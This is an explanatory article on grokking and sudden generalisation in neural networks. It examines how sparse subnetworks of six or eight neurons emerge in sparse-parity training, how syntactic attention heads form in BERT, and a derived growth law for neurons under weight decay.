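# Sparse subnetworks that form before sudden generalisation in neural networks

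## Sudden generalisation and the two tasks used to study it

A neural network usually improves gradually during training, but sometimes its score hardly moves for thousands of steps and then improves sharply. Researchers call such a jump a phase transition, a break or a breakthrough, and "sudden transition" here covers all three. In 2023, two groups of researchers tracked what happened inside a network through a sudden transition, and both found a small structure forming before the jump or around the same time. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained small networks on an artificial puzzle called sparse parity and found that a handful of neurons came to dominate the predictions as accuracy rose sharply. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018, and found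 that some of its components began to link grammatically related words before the model could reliably score a grammatical sentence above an ungrammatical one.

The two findings are less alike than they sound when described this way, and most of the differences are in the basic terms.

### What happens in training

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. Merrill and colleagues use a function called ReLU, which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. Their networks have a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, each receiving the same 40 inputs. The network's output is a weighted sum of these neurons' outputs, and its sign is the prediction.

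The norm of a neuron is the square root of the sum of its squared incoming weights. For example, a neuron with incoming weights 3 and 4 has norm 5. A neuron with a norm close to zero produces nearly the same value for every input, so it can hardly help distinguish inputs.

Training starts from random weights. At each step, gradient descent takes a batch of examples, computes the loss (a number that measures how wrong the outputs are) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Merrill and colleagues use the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - f(x)\,y)$, where $f(x)$ is the output and $y$ is the correct label, +1 or −1. Loss differs from accuracy, since an output of 0.2 for a label of +1 counts as correct but has a loss of 0.8.

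Researchers hold back part of the data as test data, which is not used to adjust the weights. A network that has only memorised its training examples scores perfectly on them but does no better than guessing on the test data. Weight decay is a penalty that shrinks every weight a little at each training step, so a weight stays large only if minimising the loss keeps increasing its size. Pruning means deleting parts of a network and checking what the rest can still do. The crudest version deletes the smallest parts first.

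### Grokking, and a drop in loss on fresh text

Power, Burda and colleagues introduced the term "grokking" in *Grokking* (2022) for generalisation to unseen data that comes suddenly, long after a network has fitted its training data. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to fill in missing entries in tables of arithmetic, for example division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around at 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. In their best-known run, they trained the network on half of the table. Accuracy on that half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, the network showed very little sign of generalisation until about step 100,000, and its accuracy matched the training half only near step 1,000,000.

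The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues found that the delay typically occurred when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise; with larger sets, training and held-out accuracy tended to rise together. In one task, multiplying permutations of five objects, they trained on about 25–30% of the table, and each 1% cut in the training data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40–50%. Weight decay helped more than any other change to training they tried. With it, the network needed less than half as much data as with most of the others. But sudden generalisation can also happen without weight decay, as it did in the million-step run.

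Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the algorithmic tasks where it first appeared. Grokking therefore depends on both the task and how the network is trained.

The loss of Chen and colleagues' BERT models fell steeply between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps, during ordinary training on more or less fresh data. This was not grokking in the sense of Power and colleagues, because the models had not already fitted a training set before they generalised. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the original model for a million steps, which they put at about 40 passes over 3.3 billion words of text, or about 25,000 steps per pass. Chen and colleagues used the same batch size and a similar collection of books and Wikipedia articles, so their models had been trained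 on most of the text at most once when the loss fell.

### Sparse parity

In the sparse parity task the input is a string of $n$ values, each +1 or −1, chosen at random. Somewhere among the $n$ positions is a hidden set $S$ of $k$ positions, fixed once for the whole task, and the label is the product of the values there:

$$y = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$$

"Sparse" means that $k$ is much smaller than $n$. Suppose $n = 6$ and $S = \{2, 3, 5\}$. For the input (+1, −1, +1, −1, −1, +1), the relevant values are −1, +1 and −1, and the label is +1. Flipping the fifth value changes the label to −1, but flipping the first, fourth or sixth leaves it unchanged. The learner is given only strings and labels, and has to find which positions determine the label.

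The task is difficult because a nearly correct guess is no more accurate than chance. If a learner guesses $\{2, 3, 6\}$, it has two of the three positions right. When its prediction is multiplied by the true label, the second and third values each appear twice and cancel, because $(-1)^2 = (+1)^2 = 1$. This leaves $x_5 x_6$, the product of two independent coin flips, which is +1 half of the time, so the guess is right on exactly half of all inputs. The guess $\{1, 4, 6\}$, with no position right, also scores exactly half. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) state in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that, over random inputs, the correlation between the label and the parity of a guessed set is 1 if the set is exactly $S$ and 0 otherwise. A learner therefore can't use accuracy to tell whether one wrong guess is closer to $S$ than another. Knowing $x_2$ alone also leaves the label at even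 odds, and for the same reason no weighted sum of the raw inputs is correlated with the label.

The data are still plentiful. In the version that Merrill and colleagues use, $n = 40$ and $k = 3$, so there are only 9,880 possible hidden sets, and each labelled example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones. After 20 examples, the expected number of wrong sets consistent with all of them is below 0.01. In general, about $k \log n$ examples are enough to determine the hidden set. Merrill and colleagues train on 1,000 examples, which is far more than a learner with unlimited computing time would need, but a tiny fraction of the roughly one trillion ($2^{40}$) possible strings.

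Searching for the right set takes a lot of computation. Theorists make this precise with the statistical query model, in which a learner sees no individual examples and can only query the average of some quantity over all the data, which it receives to within a tolerance $\tau$. As Barak and colleagues explain, any one query correlates noticeably with only about $1/\tau^2$ candidate sets, so a learner that makes $T$ queries can succeed only if $T/\tau^2$ is at least on the order of $n^k$. With a fixed tolerance, the learner therefore needs at least on the order of $n^k$ queries, which is hardly better than trying every set. For $n = 40$ and $k = 3$, $n^k$ is 64,000, while $k \log_2 n$ is about 16.

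The bound also limits gradient descent, which uses the mean gradient over a batch at each step, unless that mean is very accurate. It does not limit a learner with access to the individual examples. Such a learner can write +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, which turns each example into a linear equation, in arithmetic modulo 2, about which positions belong to $S$. Gaussian elimination, the usual way to solve simultaneous equations, then finds the solution quickly. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats parity as the standard case that separates learners with raw examples from learners with averages. Gaussian elimination works here only if the labels have no errors. If a constant share of the labels is wrong, theorists believe that the computation needed again grows as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $k$, with no real improvement over trying all subsets, as *Pareto Frontiers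 in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) sets out. This is a conjecture, with proofs only for restricted kinds of learner.

Ordinary networks do solve the puzzle. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds on cases with $n$ up to 30 and $k$ up to 4, and the number of steps grew roughly in line with the statistical query bound. Nearly all of the networks showed a long plateau followed by a sudden fall in error. They saw new random examples at every step, so they were not memorising a training set during the plateau. When Barak and colleagues reused a small fixed sample, with weight decay, the networks fitted the sample first and generalised much later, which is grokking in the strict sense. The networks that Merrill and colleagues trained on 1,000 fixed examples also belong to this second case. However, a fixed sample does not guarantee a delay. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes networks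 that learned a three-position parity on 20-bit strings from about 2,000 or about 300 training examples, and generalised without any lag when every step used the whole training set.

The task remains in use because the experimenter knows the right answer and can set its difficulty. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses the same setting, 40 positions with three hidden ones, in both a network with 1,000 hidden neurons and a transformer. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) goes up to $n = 400$ with $k = 2$ and reports that, under plain gradient descent, test error plateaus for a long time before the network groks.

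### Masked language modelling and grammar

BERT is trained on a different task, masked language modelling, which has no underlying formula to learn. The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens in a text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the model has to predict them from the words on both sides. Devlin and colleagues give the example "my dog is hairy", with "hairy" as the word to predict. The procedure usually replaces a chosen token with a blank marker, but one time in ten it substitutes a random token, and one time in ten it leaves the token unchanged. The loss is low when the model gives the original token a high probability, and training uses no grammatical labels such as "noun" or "object".

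The model holds a list of numbers for each token and revises these lists layer by layer. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. For every pair of tokens, a head computes how well a "query" derived from the first matches a "key" derived from the second, and converts the results into shares that add up to one, called attention weights. The head then mixes information from the other tokens in those proportions. Attention weights differ from the weights that training adjusts, since the head computes them afresh for each sentence. The standard-sized BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all.

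A dependency parse links each word in a sentence, except the main one, to the word it depends on grammatically, called its parent. In "The bird builds ugly nests", the main word is "builds". "Bird" is linked to "builds" as its subject and "nests" as its direct object, while "ugly" is linked to "nests" and "the" to "bird". If the model has to fill in "nests", the most useful clues are probably "builds" and "ugly", the two words linked to it in the parse.

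Some attention heads follow such links, although nothing in their design makes them do so. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested each head in a trained BERT model as a parser. For each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction. One head found the noun belonging to an article or other determiner 94.3% of the time, compared with 51.7% for always choosing the next word. Another linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the best fixed-distance rule. Across all relations, however, the best single head found the right parent for only 34.5% of words, a measure called the unlabelled attachment score (UAS). That is not far above the 26.3% from always choosing the next word, because different heads specialise in different grammatical relations. Chen and colleagues call this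 specialisation syntactic attention structure (SAS), and they followed its formation through training.

### Three meanings of "subnetwork"

A subnetwork is any part of a network considered on its own, and the literature selects the part in ways that support different conclusions.

Merrill and colleagues rank the hidden neurons by norm and delete whole neurons, starting with those of lowest norm. They stop at the smallest set that still gives the same prediction as the full network on every input in a chosen collection. That set is the active subnetwork, and the number of neurons in it is the effective sparsity (a lower number means a sparser network).

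Other work on pruning selects individual weights. A mask marks each connection as kept or deleted, so a neuron can keep only three of its forty inputs. The network of Merrill and colleagues has 1,000 hidden neurons but 41,000 connections, so a mask allows a much finer selection. It could pick out a sparse structure, spread across many neurons, that a ranking by neuron norm would miss.

In the BERT case, Chen and colleagues select attention heads by how well they match grammar. They use a probe, a simple measurement of the model's internals that leaves them unchanged, to find the one head for each grammatical relation whose strongest attention most often falls on the correct word according to a reference parse. These heads are a subnetwork only in the looser sense that they match an outside description of grammar. The probe alone cannot show whether the model's grammatical ability depends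 on them, or whether they could produce BERT's predictions without the rest of the model.

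## From a dense network to six or eight neurons in sparse parity

Merrill and colleagues presented their parity experiment at a workshop of ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference. Their network is small enough to write in one line:

$$f(x) = u^{\top}\sigma(Wx + b)$$

The input $x$ is the string of 40 values. Each row of the matrix $W$ holds one neuron's incoming weights, $b$ holds the constant that each neuron adds, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, and $u$ holds the weight on each neuron's output in the final sum. The final sum has no added constant, so the network makes no prediction when every neuron outputs zero.

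Merrill and colleagues trained this network by stochastic gradient descent, in batches of 32 examples, with a weight decay of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1 (the factor that turns a gradient into a step). They trained it five times, each time with new starting weights and a new set of 1,000 training strings, and scored every run on the same 100 test strings. They then repeated the experiment with a tenth of the weight decay and, separately, with four hidden positions instead of three. They describe both sets of results as consistent with the main runs.

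A test set of 100 strings is large enough to show the jump from chance to perfect accuracy seen in these runs, but too small to compare networks whose accuracies differ by a few points. A network that guesses will usually score between 40 and 60, and a network that gets all 100 right could still have a true error rate of up to about 3%.

The delay between fitting the training set and generalising is modest in this setup. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, used almost the same settings, with 20 runs per configuration. On average, his unmodified network reached perfect training accuracy at epoch 70 (about 2,200 steps) and perfect test accuracy at epoch 137 (about 4,400 steps), where an epoch is one pass through the training set. It took roughly twice as long to generalise as to fit its data, compared with about a thousand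 times as long in the best-known run of Power and colleagues.

### Deleting neurons until a prediction changes

Merrill and colleagues measure effective sparsity throughout training by looking for the smallest set of largest-norm neurons that reproduces all of the full network's predictions. They do not retrain the remaining neurons. Because they compare the pruned network's predictions with the full network's, not with the correct labels, they need no test data. They point out that they can detect the change in sparsity that accompanies the jump in test accuracy from the training inputs alone.

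The measure is strict, because one disagreement among 1,000 inputs is enough to rule out a set of neurons. If 50 neurons reproduce 999 of the predictions, the effective sparsity is still above 50. Early in training, many outputs are probably close to zero, where a small change can flip their sign, so the measure may overstate how many neurons account for most of the network's output. It also considers only 1,000 candidate sets, each one neuron larger than the last. A smaller set might reproduce the predictions equally well, but the procedure finds it only if its neurons have the largest norms.

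Another problem with ranking neurons by their incoming weights is that a neuron's influence on the output also depends on its outgoing weight. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weight doesn't change the network's output, but it doubles the neuron's norm and moves it up the ranking. Weight decay reduces this imbalance because it penalises the sum of the squared weights, which, for a given product of incoming norm and outgoing weight, is smallest when the two are equal. The ranking is therefore probably a fair guide to influence late in training, but a poorer one near the start.

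Merrill and colleagues call the active subnetwork at the end of training the generalising subnetwork, and they follow its neurons back through earlier checkpoints. They compare it with the complementary subnetwork, which contains the remaining 992 or 994 neurons, and with a random control set as large as the generalising subnetwork. For each group they track the average norm and the faithfulness, which is the share of the 100 test strings on which the group alone predicts the same label as the full network. Two unrelated predictors agree about half the time, so a faithfulness of about 50% is no better than chance.

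A subnetwork's faithfulness differs from its accuracy as long as the full network makes mistakes. Before the jump, the full network is wrong on about half of the test strings, and a faithful subnetwork would make the same mistakes. After the jump, the full network is right every time, so a subnetwork's faithfulness equals its accuracy.

### The order of events

For most of the plateau, the three groups have similar average norms. Slightly before test accuracy jumps, the average norm of the generalising subnetwork starts to rise rapidly. Effective sparsity changes as accuracy jumps, with the active subnetwork shrinking by orders of magnitude. The generalising subnetwork also becomes more faithful during the jump, until its few neurons account for all of the full network's predictions. The complementary neurons become less faithful after the jump.

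Of these three quantities, only the norm changes before the jump, and Merrill and colleagues don't say how many steps "slightly before" means. Sparsification happens at the same time as the jump, so it can't be used to predict it.

The early rise in norm could be part of one gradual process rather than the first of two separate events. The predicted label depends only on the sign of the network's output, so a few neurons can grow for some time before they change it. Suppose that for some test string the dense part of the network contributes −0.5 to the output, while the growing neurons contribute first +0.1, then +0.3, then +0.6. The label flips only at the last step. A steady increase in these neurons' influence would therefore show up in their norms before it showed up in accuracy, effective sparsity or faithfulness, which all depend on the predicted label.

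Merrill and colleagues also plot the norms of individual neurons. The neurons that dominate when training accuracy first passes 98% grow slightly before the jump and then shrink almost to nothing. The neurons of the final subnetwork are nearly inactive during this early phase and then grow steeply. Merrill and colleagues therefore describe grokking as a competition between a dense subnetwork and a sparse one, a metaphor for two groups of neurons that feed into the same sum, one shrinking while the other grows.

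Networks trained on other tasks can also become sparser as they grok. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) describes deeper networks trained on a classification task built from physicists' standard model of a magnet. Between epochs 10,000 and 17,000, during grokking, a substantial fraction of their neurons became inactive and many weights approached zero. This agrees with the timing in the parity network. Without weight decay, the sparsity stayed constant and the network did not grok. However, weight decay shrinks weights whether or not the network generalises, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of sparsity from that of weight decay.

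### What six or eight neurons could compute

The five trained networks ended with active subnetworks of 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Merrill and colleagues noticed that two circuits one can write by hand for three-position parity also have 6 and 8 neurons, and they suspect that the networks learned something similar.

The eight-neuron circuit gives every case its own neuron. Three values of ±1 can form eight patterns, four with the product +1 and four with the product −1. For the pattern (+1, −1, +1), the neuron is

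$$\sigma(x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 2)$$

If the input matches the pattern, the three terms add up to 3 and the neuron outputs 1. If one value is wrong, the terms add up to 1, the total with the bias is −1, and ReLU outputs 0. Exactly one of the eight neurons is active on any input. Its outgoing weight, +1 or −1 as set by the product of its pattern, gives the correct label. Logicians call a rule that joins complete patterns with "or" a disjunctive normal form. For $k$ hidden positions, this construction needs $2^k$ neurons.

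Merrill and colleagues found a way to save two of the eight. Four neurons still detect the four patterns with the product +1, now with an outgoing weight of +10. The other two neurons, with an outgoing weight of −1, share the four patterns with the product −1 between them. One of them is

$$\sigma(-x_1 - x_2 + 10x_3 - 9)$$

It outputs 1 on (+1, −1, +1) and (−1, +1, +1), where the product is −1. It also outputs 3 on (−1, −1, +1), where the product is +1 and the neuron should output 0. But one of the four detectors contributes +10 on that input, so the total is +7 and the sign is still correct. The other shared neuron does the same for inputs with $x_3 = -1$. The network outputs −1 on four of the eight patterns, +7 on two and +10 on two, and the sign is always correct.

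An anonymous reviewer showed Merrill and colleagues that four neurons are enough to compute the label. The label depends only on how many of the three values are −1, which is determined by their sum $X = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$. This sum can be −3, −1, 1 or 3. The four neurons are $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = \sigma(X - 1)$, $h_3 = \sigma(X + 1)$ and $h_4 = \sigma(-X - 1)$, and the output is $h_1 + 2h_2 - h_3 - h_4$.

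| Sum $X$ | Values equal to −1 | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | Output | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 + 4 − 4 = +1 | +1 |

None of the five networks ended with four neurons, and Merrill and colleagues conclude that their networks do not appear to find the four-neuron solution. The neuron counts are weak evidence for this conclusion and for the presence of the other two circuits.

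One reason is that a trained network can contain duplicate neurons. If two neurons do the same job, the pruning procedure may count both, so a four-neuron solution has size six if two of its neurons are duplicated and size eight if all four are.

Another is that the pruning procedure would have trouble isolating the four-neuron circuit even if a network had learned it exactly. The neuron $h_1$ outputs 1 whatever the input, so all its incoming weights are zero. If the norm leaves out the constant, as in the definition used here, $h_1$ has norm zero and comes last in the ranking. Removing $h_1$ changes the outputs in the table to −2, 0, −2 and 0, and half of the inputs no longer have a label. To keep $h_1$, the procedure would have to keep almost every other neuron in the layer, so a network with this four-neuron solution would count as dense.

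The weights of the surviving neurons would be better evidence than their number. In the eight-neuron circuit, each neuron has equally large weights on the three relevant inputs, and the neurons together cover all eight combinations of signs. In the six-neuron circuit, two neurons put more weight on one input than on the other two. In the four-neuron circuit, each neuron's three weights have the same sign. Merrill and colleagues report each neuron's norm, which combines all 40 incoming weights into one number, but not the weights.

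There are also other candidates. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) derives the best possible parity network under a different criterion. It asks which weights of a given overall size produce the largest margin, meaning the gap by which the network prefers the correct answer to the wrong one in the worst case. The theorem covers networks whose neurons raise their input to the power $k$, where those of Merrill and colleagues apply ReLU. For $k = 3$, four such neurons can compute parity exactly, because

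$$(x_1+x_2+x_3)^3 - (x_1+x_2-x_3)^3 - (x_1-x_2+x_3)^3 - (-x_1+x_2+x_3)^3 = 24\,x_1x_2x_3$$

whenever each value is ±1. According to the theorem, every neuron that is not zero in a maximum-margin network ignores the irrelevant inputs and has equally large weights on the relevant ones. The result requires a width of at least $2^{k-1}$, and networks trained by gradient descent with a matching penalty on the weights came close to the predicted solution. It does not carry over directly to ReLU networks with constants, but it shows that neurons with equal weights on the three relevant inputs need not be pattern detectors.

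A larger $k$ would distinguish the candidates. With $k = 4$, the pattern-matching circuit needs 16 neurons and the margin theorem requires a width of at least 8, while a circuit based on the sum of the hidden values needs only $k + 1 = 5$ neurons. Merrill and colleagues plot the effective sparsity of networks with $k = 4$ over training, but they do not state the final sizes or compare them with 16, so they do not confirm the most useful prediction of the pattern-matching hypothesis.

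Leon's modified networks provide more subnetwork sizes for $k = 3$, measured by the same pruning rule. His most effective changes were a mask that keeps only 35% of the connections into the hidden layer, and a threshold that rises for neurons that are active too often and falls for those active too rarely. With both changes, the active subnetwork averaged about 7.2 neurons over 20 runs, and in his fastest configuration it averaged about 7.4, compared with 6.8 in the five original runs. These averages are consistent with a mixture of six-neuron and eight-neuron subnetworks, but also with many other mixtures. Two further configurations averaged 11 and 24 neurons, perhaps because of a few runs with large subnetworks, and both reached perfect test accuracy. Subnetworks of six or eight neurons are therefore common on this task but not necessary for solving it.

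A network does not have to be sparse to compute parity correctly, because the computation can be spread across most of the layer. *Grokking Can Be Steered* also describes a training rule that evens out how much different parts of the network contribute, applied to 20-bit networks that learned parity without a delay. With the larger training set, the rule raised a score for participation in the computation from 0.15 to 0.96, and test accuracy was 1.000 with and without it. With the smaller set, participation rose from 0.08 to 0.89 and accuracy fell from 1.000 to 0.988. Each condition had only three runs, and the result does not bear on what happens during grokking because these networks learned without a delay.

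### Whether the dense network only memorises

Merrill and colleagues argue that the dense phase involves more than memorisation, and that a network can start to learn the rule before the jump. They trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads on arithmetic tables like those Power and colleagues had used, three times each on addition and division. On addition, its held-out accuracy was above chance well before it grokked, whereas on division it got almost none of the held-out entries right before that point.

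Addition, unlike division, gives the same result in either order. If 3 + 5 is in the training half of the table and 5 + 3 is held out, a network that ignores the order of the two numbers gets the held-out entry right without being able to add. Merrill and colleagues calculated what share of the table a network could solve by swapping the two numbers and looking up the memorised answer. The transformer's accuracy before grokking matched that share. The early network had learned that order is irrelevant, which holds beyond its training data, but it had not yet learned to add.

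The match between the two numbers makes this result convincing for addition, but it is much weaker evidence about parity. The transformer differs from the parity network in architecture and optimiser (AdamW) and has a hundred times the weight decay, and Merrill and colleagues report its accuracy without looking for sparse or dense subnetworks. In the parity runs, test accuracy stayed near chance until the jump, so there is no partial success on new strings to explain. The dense parity network may have learned something general that doesn't show up in its accuracy, but the addition experiment is no evidence that it did.

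### Neurons chosen in hindsight

Merrill and colleagues selected the neurons with the largest norms at the end of training as the generalising subnetwork. All the groups had similar norms earlier in training, so neurons chosen this way were bound to grow relative to the others.

If the norms of 1,000 neurons drift up and down at random, the six neurons with the largest final norms will have an average norm that rises over time, while the average of six randomly chosen neurons will not. Merrill and colleagues' random control has the same size as the generalising subnetwork, but they did not pick it by its final norm, so selection alone would produce a gap between the two curves even in a network that had learned nothing.

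Faithfulness has a similar problem at the last checkpoint. The procedure keeps adding neurons until the subnetwork agrees with the full network on the inputs used for pruning, so near-perfect agreement on the 100 test strings is hardly surprising.

In the random network, the six norms would drift apart gradually over the whole of training, but in the trained networks they rise steeply, starting shortly before test accuracy jumps. The small number of neurons is also informative, because the six largest of 1,000 similar neurons would reproduce the network's predictions poorly. If the trained networks had held several copies of the solution, deleting the largest would have left the predictions mostly intact. The complementary neurons perform poorly after the jump, so these networks evidently held no complete second copy.

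The neurons that Merrill and colleagues picked early, when training accuracy passed 98%, provide a partial check in the other direction. Neurons chosen for being large at one moment tend to be less exceptional later, so this selection favours decline. But that tendency would bring them back towards the layer's average, and cannot explain why most of the layer shrinks almost to zero.

A stricter test would be to predict which neurons will form the subnetwork before the jump, using a rule fixed in advance, and then count how many of them remain in it at the end. Selecting neurons by norm does not look promising for most of the plateau, because the future subnetwork has about the same average norm as any other group during that time.

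### Growth as a cause

Merrill and colleagues think the sparse subnetwork's takeover is "likely a causal effect of norm growth". This is partly because the output is a sum over neurons, so if a few neurons grow while the rest shrink, the few will eventually determine its sign. Sparsity is usually associated with small weights, but they explain in a footnote that growing weights should make the network sparser because large weights drown out the others.

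Growth may be a by-product of learning the right inputs rather than what makes the network generalise. A neuron's norm does not show which inputs its weights favour. A neuron might become useful by turning towards the three relevant inputs, and grow only because a larger contribution from it now lowers the loss.

*Feature Learning Dynamics Under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task* gives some support to this reading. It tracks the neural tangent kernel, a table that describes, for every pair of inputs, how strongly a training step on one affects the output on the other. While the network overfits, the main patterns in this table do not line up with the input bits that determine the label, but they shift to those bits as delayed generalisation begins. The network's features therefore change at roughly the same time as the norms do in Merrill and colleagues' experiment, and the two changes cannot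 be distinguished using curves of average norm.

One could intervene by holding the norms of the selected neurons fixed while letting their directions change, or by enlarging the neurons early to see whether generalisation comes sooner. Merrill and colleagues did neither. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) discusses their result and conjectures that parity networks grok because the solution is sparse, but leaves testing this to future work.

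Two later studies did intervene on parity networks, but on the network as a whole. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) studies the total norm of all the weights. At a fixed weight decay, the total norm at the moment of grokking varied by only about 3% across a fourfold range of learning rates, while the time to grok varied about fourfold. Holding the total norm high had the same effect as weaker weight decay. On modular arithmetic, however, holding it high slowed the network down in a way that no setting of weight decay could match. The total norm is too coarse to test the claim of Merrill and colleagues, because it combines a few neurons whose norms grow with hundreds whose norms shrink.

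In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) changed the weight decay for 500 epochs, then restored it. They repeated this at many points along the plateau, with changes of ten different strengths. Their version of the task has strings of 50 values, three of them relevant, and their network has four hidden layers of 128 neurons. Early in the plateau, the effects of these changes on the time of generalisation followed no stable order. Later in the plateau, while test accuracy was still at chance, larger increases in weight decay made the network generalise earlier, and larger decreases made it generalise later. Because weight decay acts on every weight at once, the experiment does not isolate the neurons that end up in a sparse subnetwork.

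Lin and Wang also report how often their networks matched the standard picture of grokking, a long flat plateau followed by one sharp jump. They trained 508 networks on the parity task and kept those with a gap of at least 5,000 epochs between fitting the training set and reaching 60% test accuracy, a quick rise without reversals, and a final accuracy of at least 95%. In this setup, 24 networks qualified, fewer than one in twenty. The criteria are demanding, and the architecture and optimiser differ from those of Merrill and colleagues.

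## Why a few neurons grow while the rest shrink

Weight decay shrinks every neuron by the same proportion at each step, so it can't by itself explain why the parity networks of Merrill and colleagues ended up with six or eight large neurons and nearly a thousand tiny ones. The difference must come from the loss. For a network with one hidden layer, a short calculation shows how the loss and weight decay together determine each neuron's growth rate.

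### A growth law for single neurons

The network's output is a sum over neurons, $f(x) = \sum_j u_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x)$. Each neuron's constant is included in $w_j$ as the weight on an extra input that is always 1. Training minimises the mean loss plus $\lambda/2$ times the sum of all squared weights. Gradient flow is an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which time $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate.

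Let $e(x)$ be the rate at which the loss on example $x$ falls as the output rises. For the hinge loss, $e(x)$ equals the label $y$ as long as the margin $f(x)\,y$ is below 1, and zero after that. With angle brackets for the mean over the training set, the weights of any one neuron obey

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \langle e\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\rangle - \lambda u, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = u\,\langle e\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x\rangle - \lambda w$$

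Now multiply the first equation by $u$ and take the dot product of the second with $w$. ReLU either passes its input unchanged or outputs zero, so $\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,(w\cdot x) = \sigma(w\cdot x)$, and the two loss terms become identical. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves only the decay:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\lVert w\rVert^2 - u^2\right) = -2\lambda\left(\lVert w\rVert^2 - u^2\right)$$

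Any imbalance between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights therefore dies away, and both approach a common size $r$. Setting $w = r\hat w$ and $u = s\,r$, where $\hat w$ has length 1 and $s$ is +1 or −1, gives the growth law:

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = r\,(g - \lambda), \qquad g = s\,\langle e(x)\,\sigma(\hat w\cdot x)\rangle$$

The quantity $g$ measures how well the neuron, scaled to unit size, corrects the whole network's remaining errors. The neuron grows exponentially if $g$ is above $\lambda$ and decays if it is below.

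Suppose two neurons start with the same norm, the learning rate is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.01. One neuron has $g = 0.03$ and the other has $g = 0$. After 2,000 steps, $t = 200$. The first neuron's norm has grown by a factor of $e^4$, about 55, and the second's has shrunk by a factor of $e^2$, about 7, so their norms differ by a factor of $e^6$, about 400. A neuron's contribution to the output is $s\,r^2\,\sigma(\hat w\cdot x)$, which scales with the square of its norm, so the contributions differ by a factor of about $e^{12}$, or 160,000. A modest but steady difference in usefulness is enough to make one neuron's contribution negligible. At a given time, the ratio depends only on the difference in $g$, so it would be the same with any weight decay.

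The same equations also describe how a neuron turns. Once its weights are balanced, its direction changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\hat w}{dt} = s\,(I - \hat w\hat w^{\top})\,\langle e\,\sigma'(\hat w\cdot x)\,x\rangle$$

in which neither $r$ nor $\lambda$ appears. The neuron turns in whichever direction raises its own $g$ fastest, given the current errors. Weight decay affects the turning only indirectly, by changing which errors remain. This supports the suspicion that norm growth follows from learning the right inputs: a neuron has to point in a useful direction before it can outgrow the others.

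### Chance correlations and real ones

In the parity task, one can estimate $g$ by hand. For example, a neuron with weights +1, −1 and +1 on the three relevant inputs, −1 on the constant input and zero on everything else has norm 2. It outputs 2 on the pattern (+1, −1, +1) and 0 on the other seven patterns, so when scaled to norm 1 it outputs 1 on an eighth of all strings. If its outgoing weight has the right sign, its $g$ is 0.125 when all the strings with its pattern have margins below 1. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it keeps growing until fewer than 8% of those strings have margins below 1.

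A neuron with random weights has almost no systematic relation to the label, but it will correlate with it by chance in a sample of 1,000 strings. At the start of training, its $g$ is typically about 0.02 in size. Roughly a third of such neurons have a $g$ above 0.01, and these grow and turn towards directions that fit the sample better, which is what memorisation means in terms of the growth law. With 100,000 strings, a typical chance value would be 0.002 and hardly any random neurons would start out growing, while the pattern detector's $g$ would still be 0.125.

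The memorising neurons have a head start because no neuron begins as a pattern detector. Each neuron starts with random weights on all 40 inputs, and its weight vector has to rotate a long way before its $g$ reflects the parity rule.

Once every training margin is at least 1, the hinge loss gives no error signal, so $g$ is zero for every neuron and all of them shrink at the same rate. The output shrinks twice as fast as the norms, so a margin of 1.5 falls back to 1 after about 200 steps. Errors then reappear, and the neurons that correct them best regain the most norm. The process can settle only when every surviving neuron has $g = \lambda$. Merrill and colleagues likewise attribute the sparsification to weight decay, which dominates once the loss on the data is almost zero.

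Weight decay also favours few surviving neurons. For a balanced neuron, the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}(u^2 + \lVert w\rVert^2)$ equals $\lambda r^2$, which is proportional to the size of the neuron's contribution rather than its square. Suppose some group of strings needs an output of 1, and one neuron supplies 1 per unit of $r^2$ while another supplies 0.5. The penalty is $\lambda$ using only the first neuron, $2\lambda$ using only the second, and $1.5\lambda$ if each supplies half the output. It is smallest when the second neuron is left out. A penalty proportional to the square, $r^4$, would instead favour a mixture, with $r^2 = 0.8$ for the first neuron and $0.4$ for the second.

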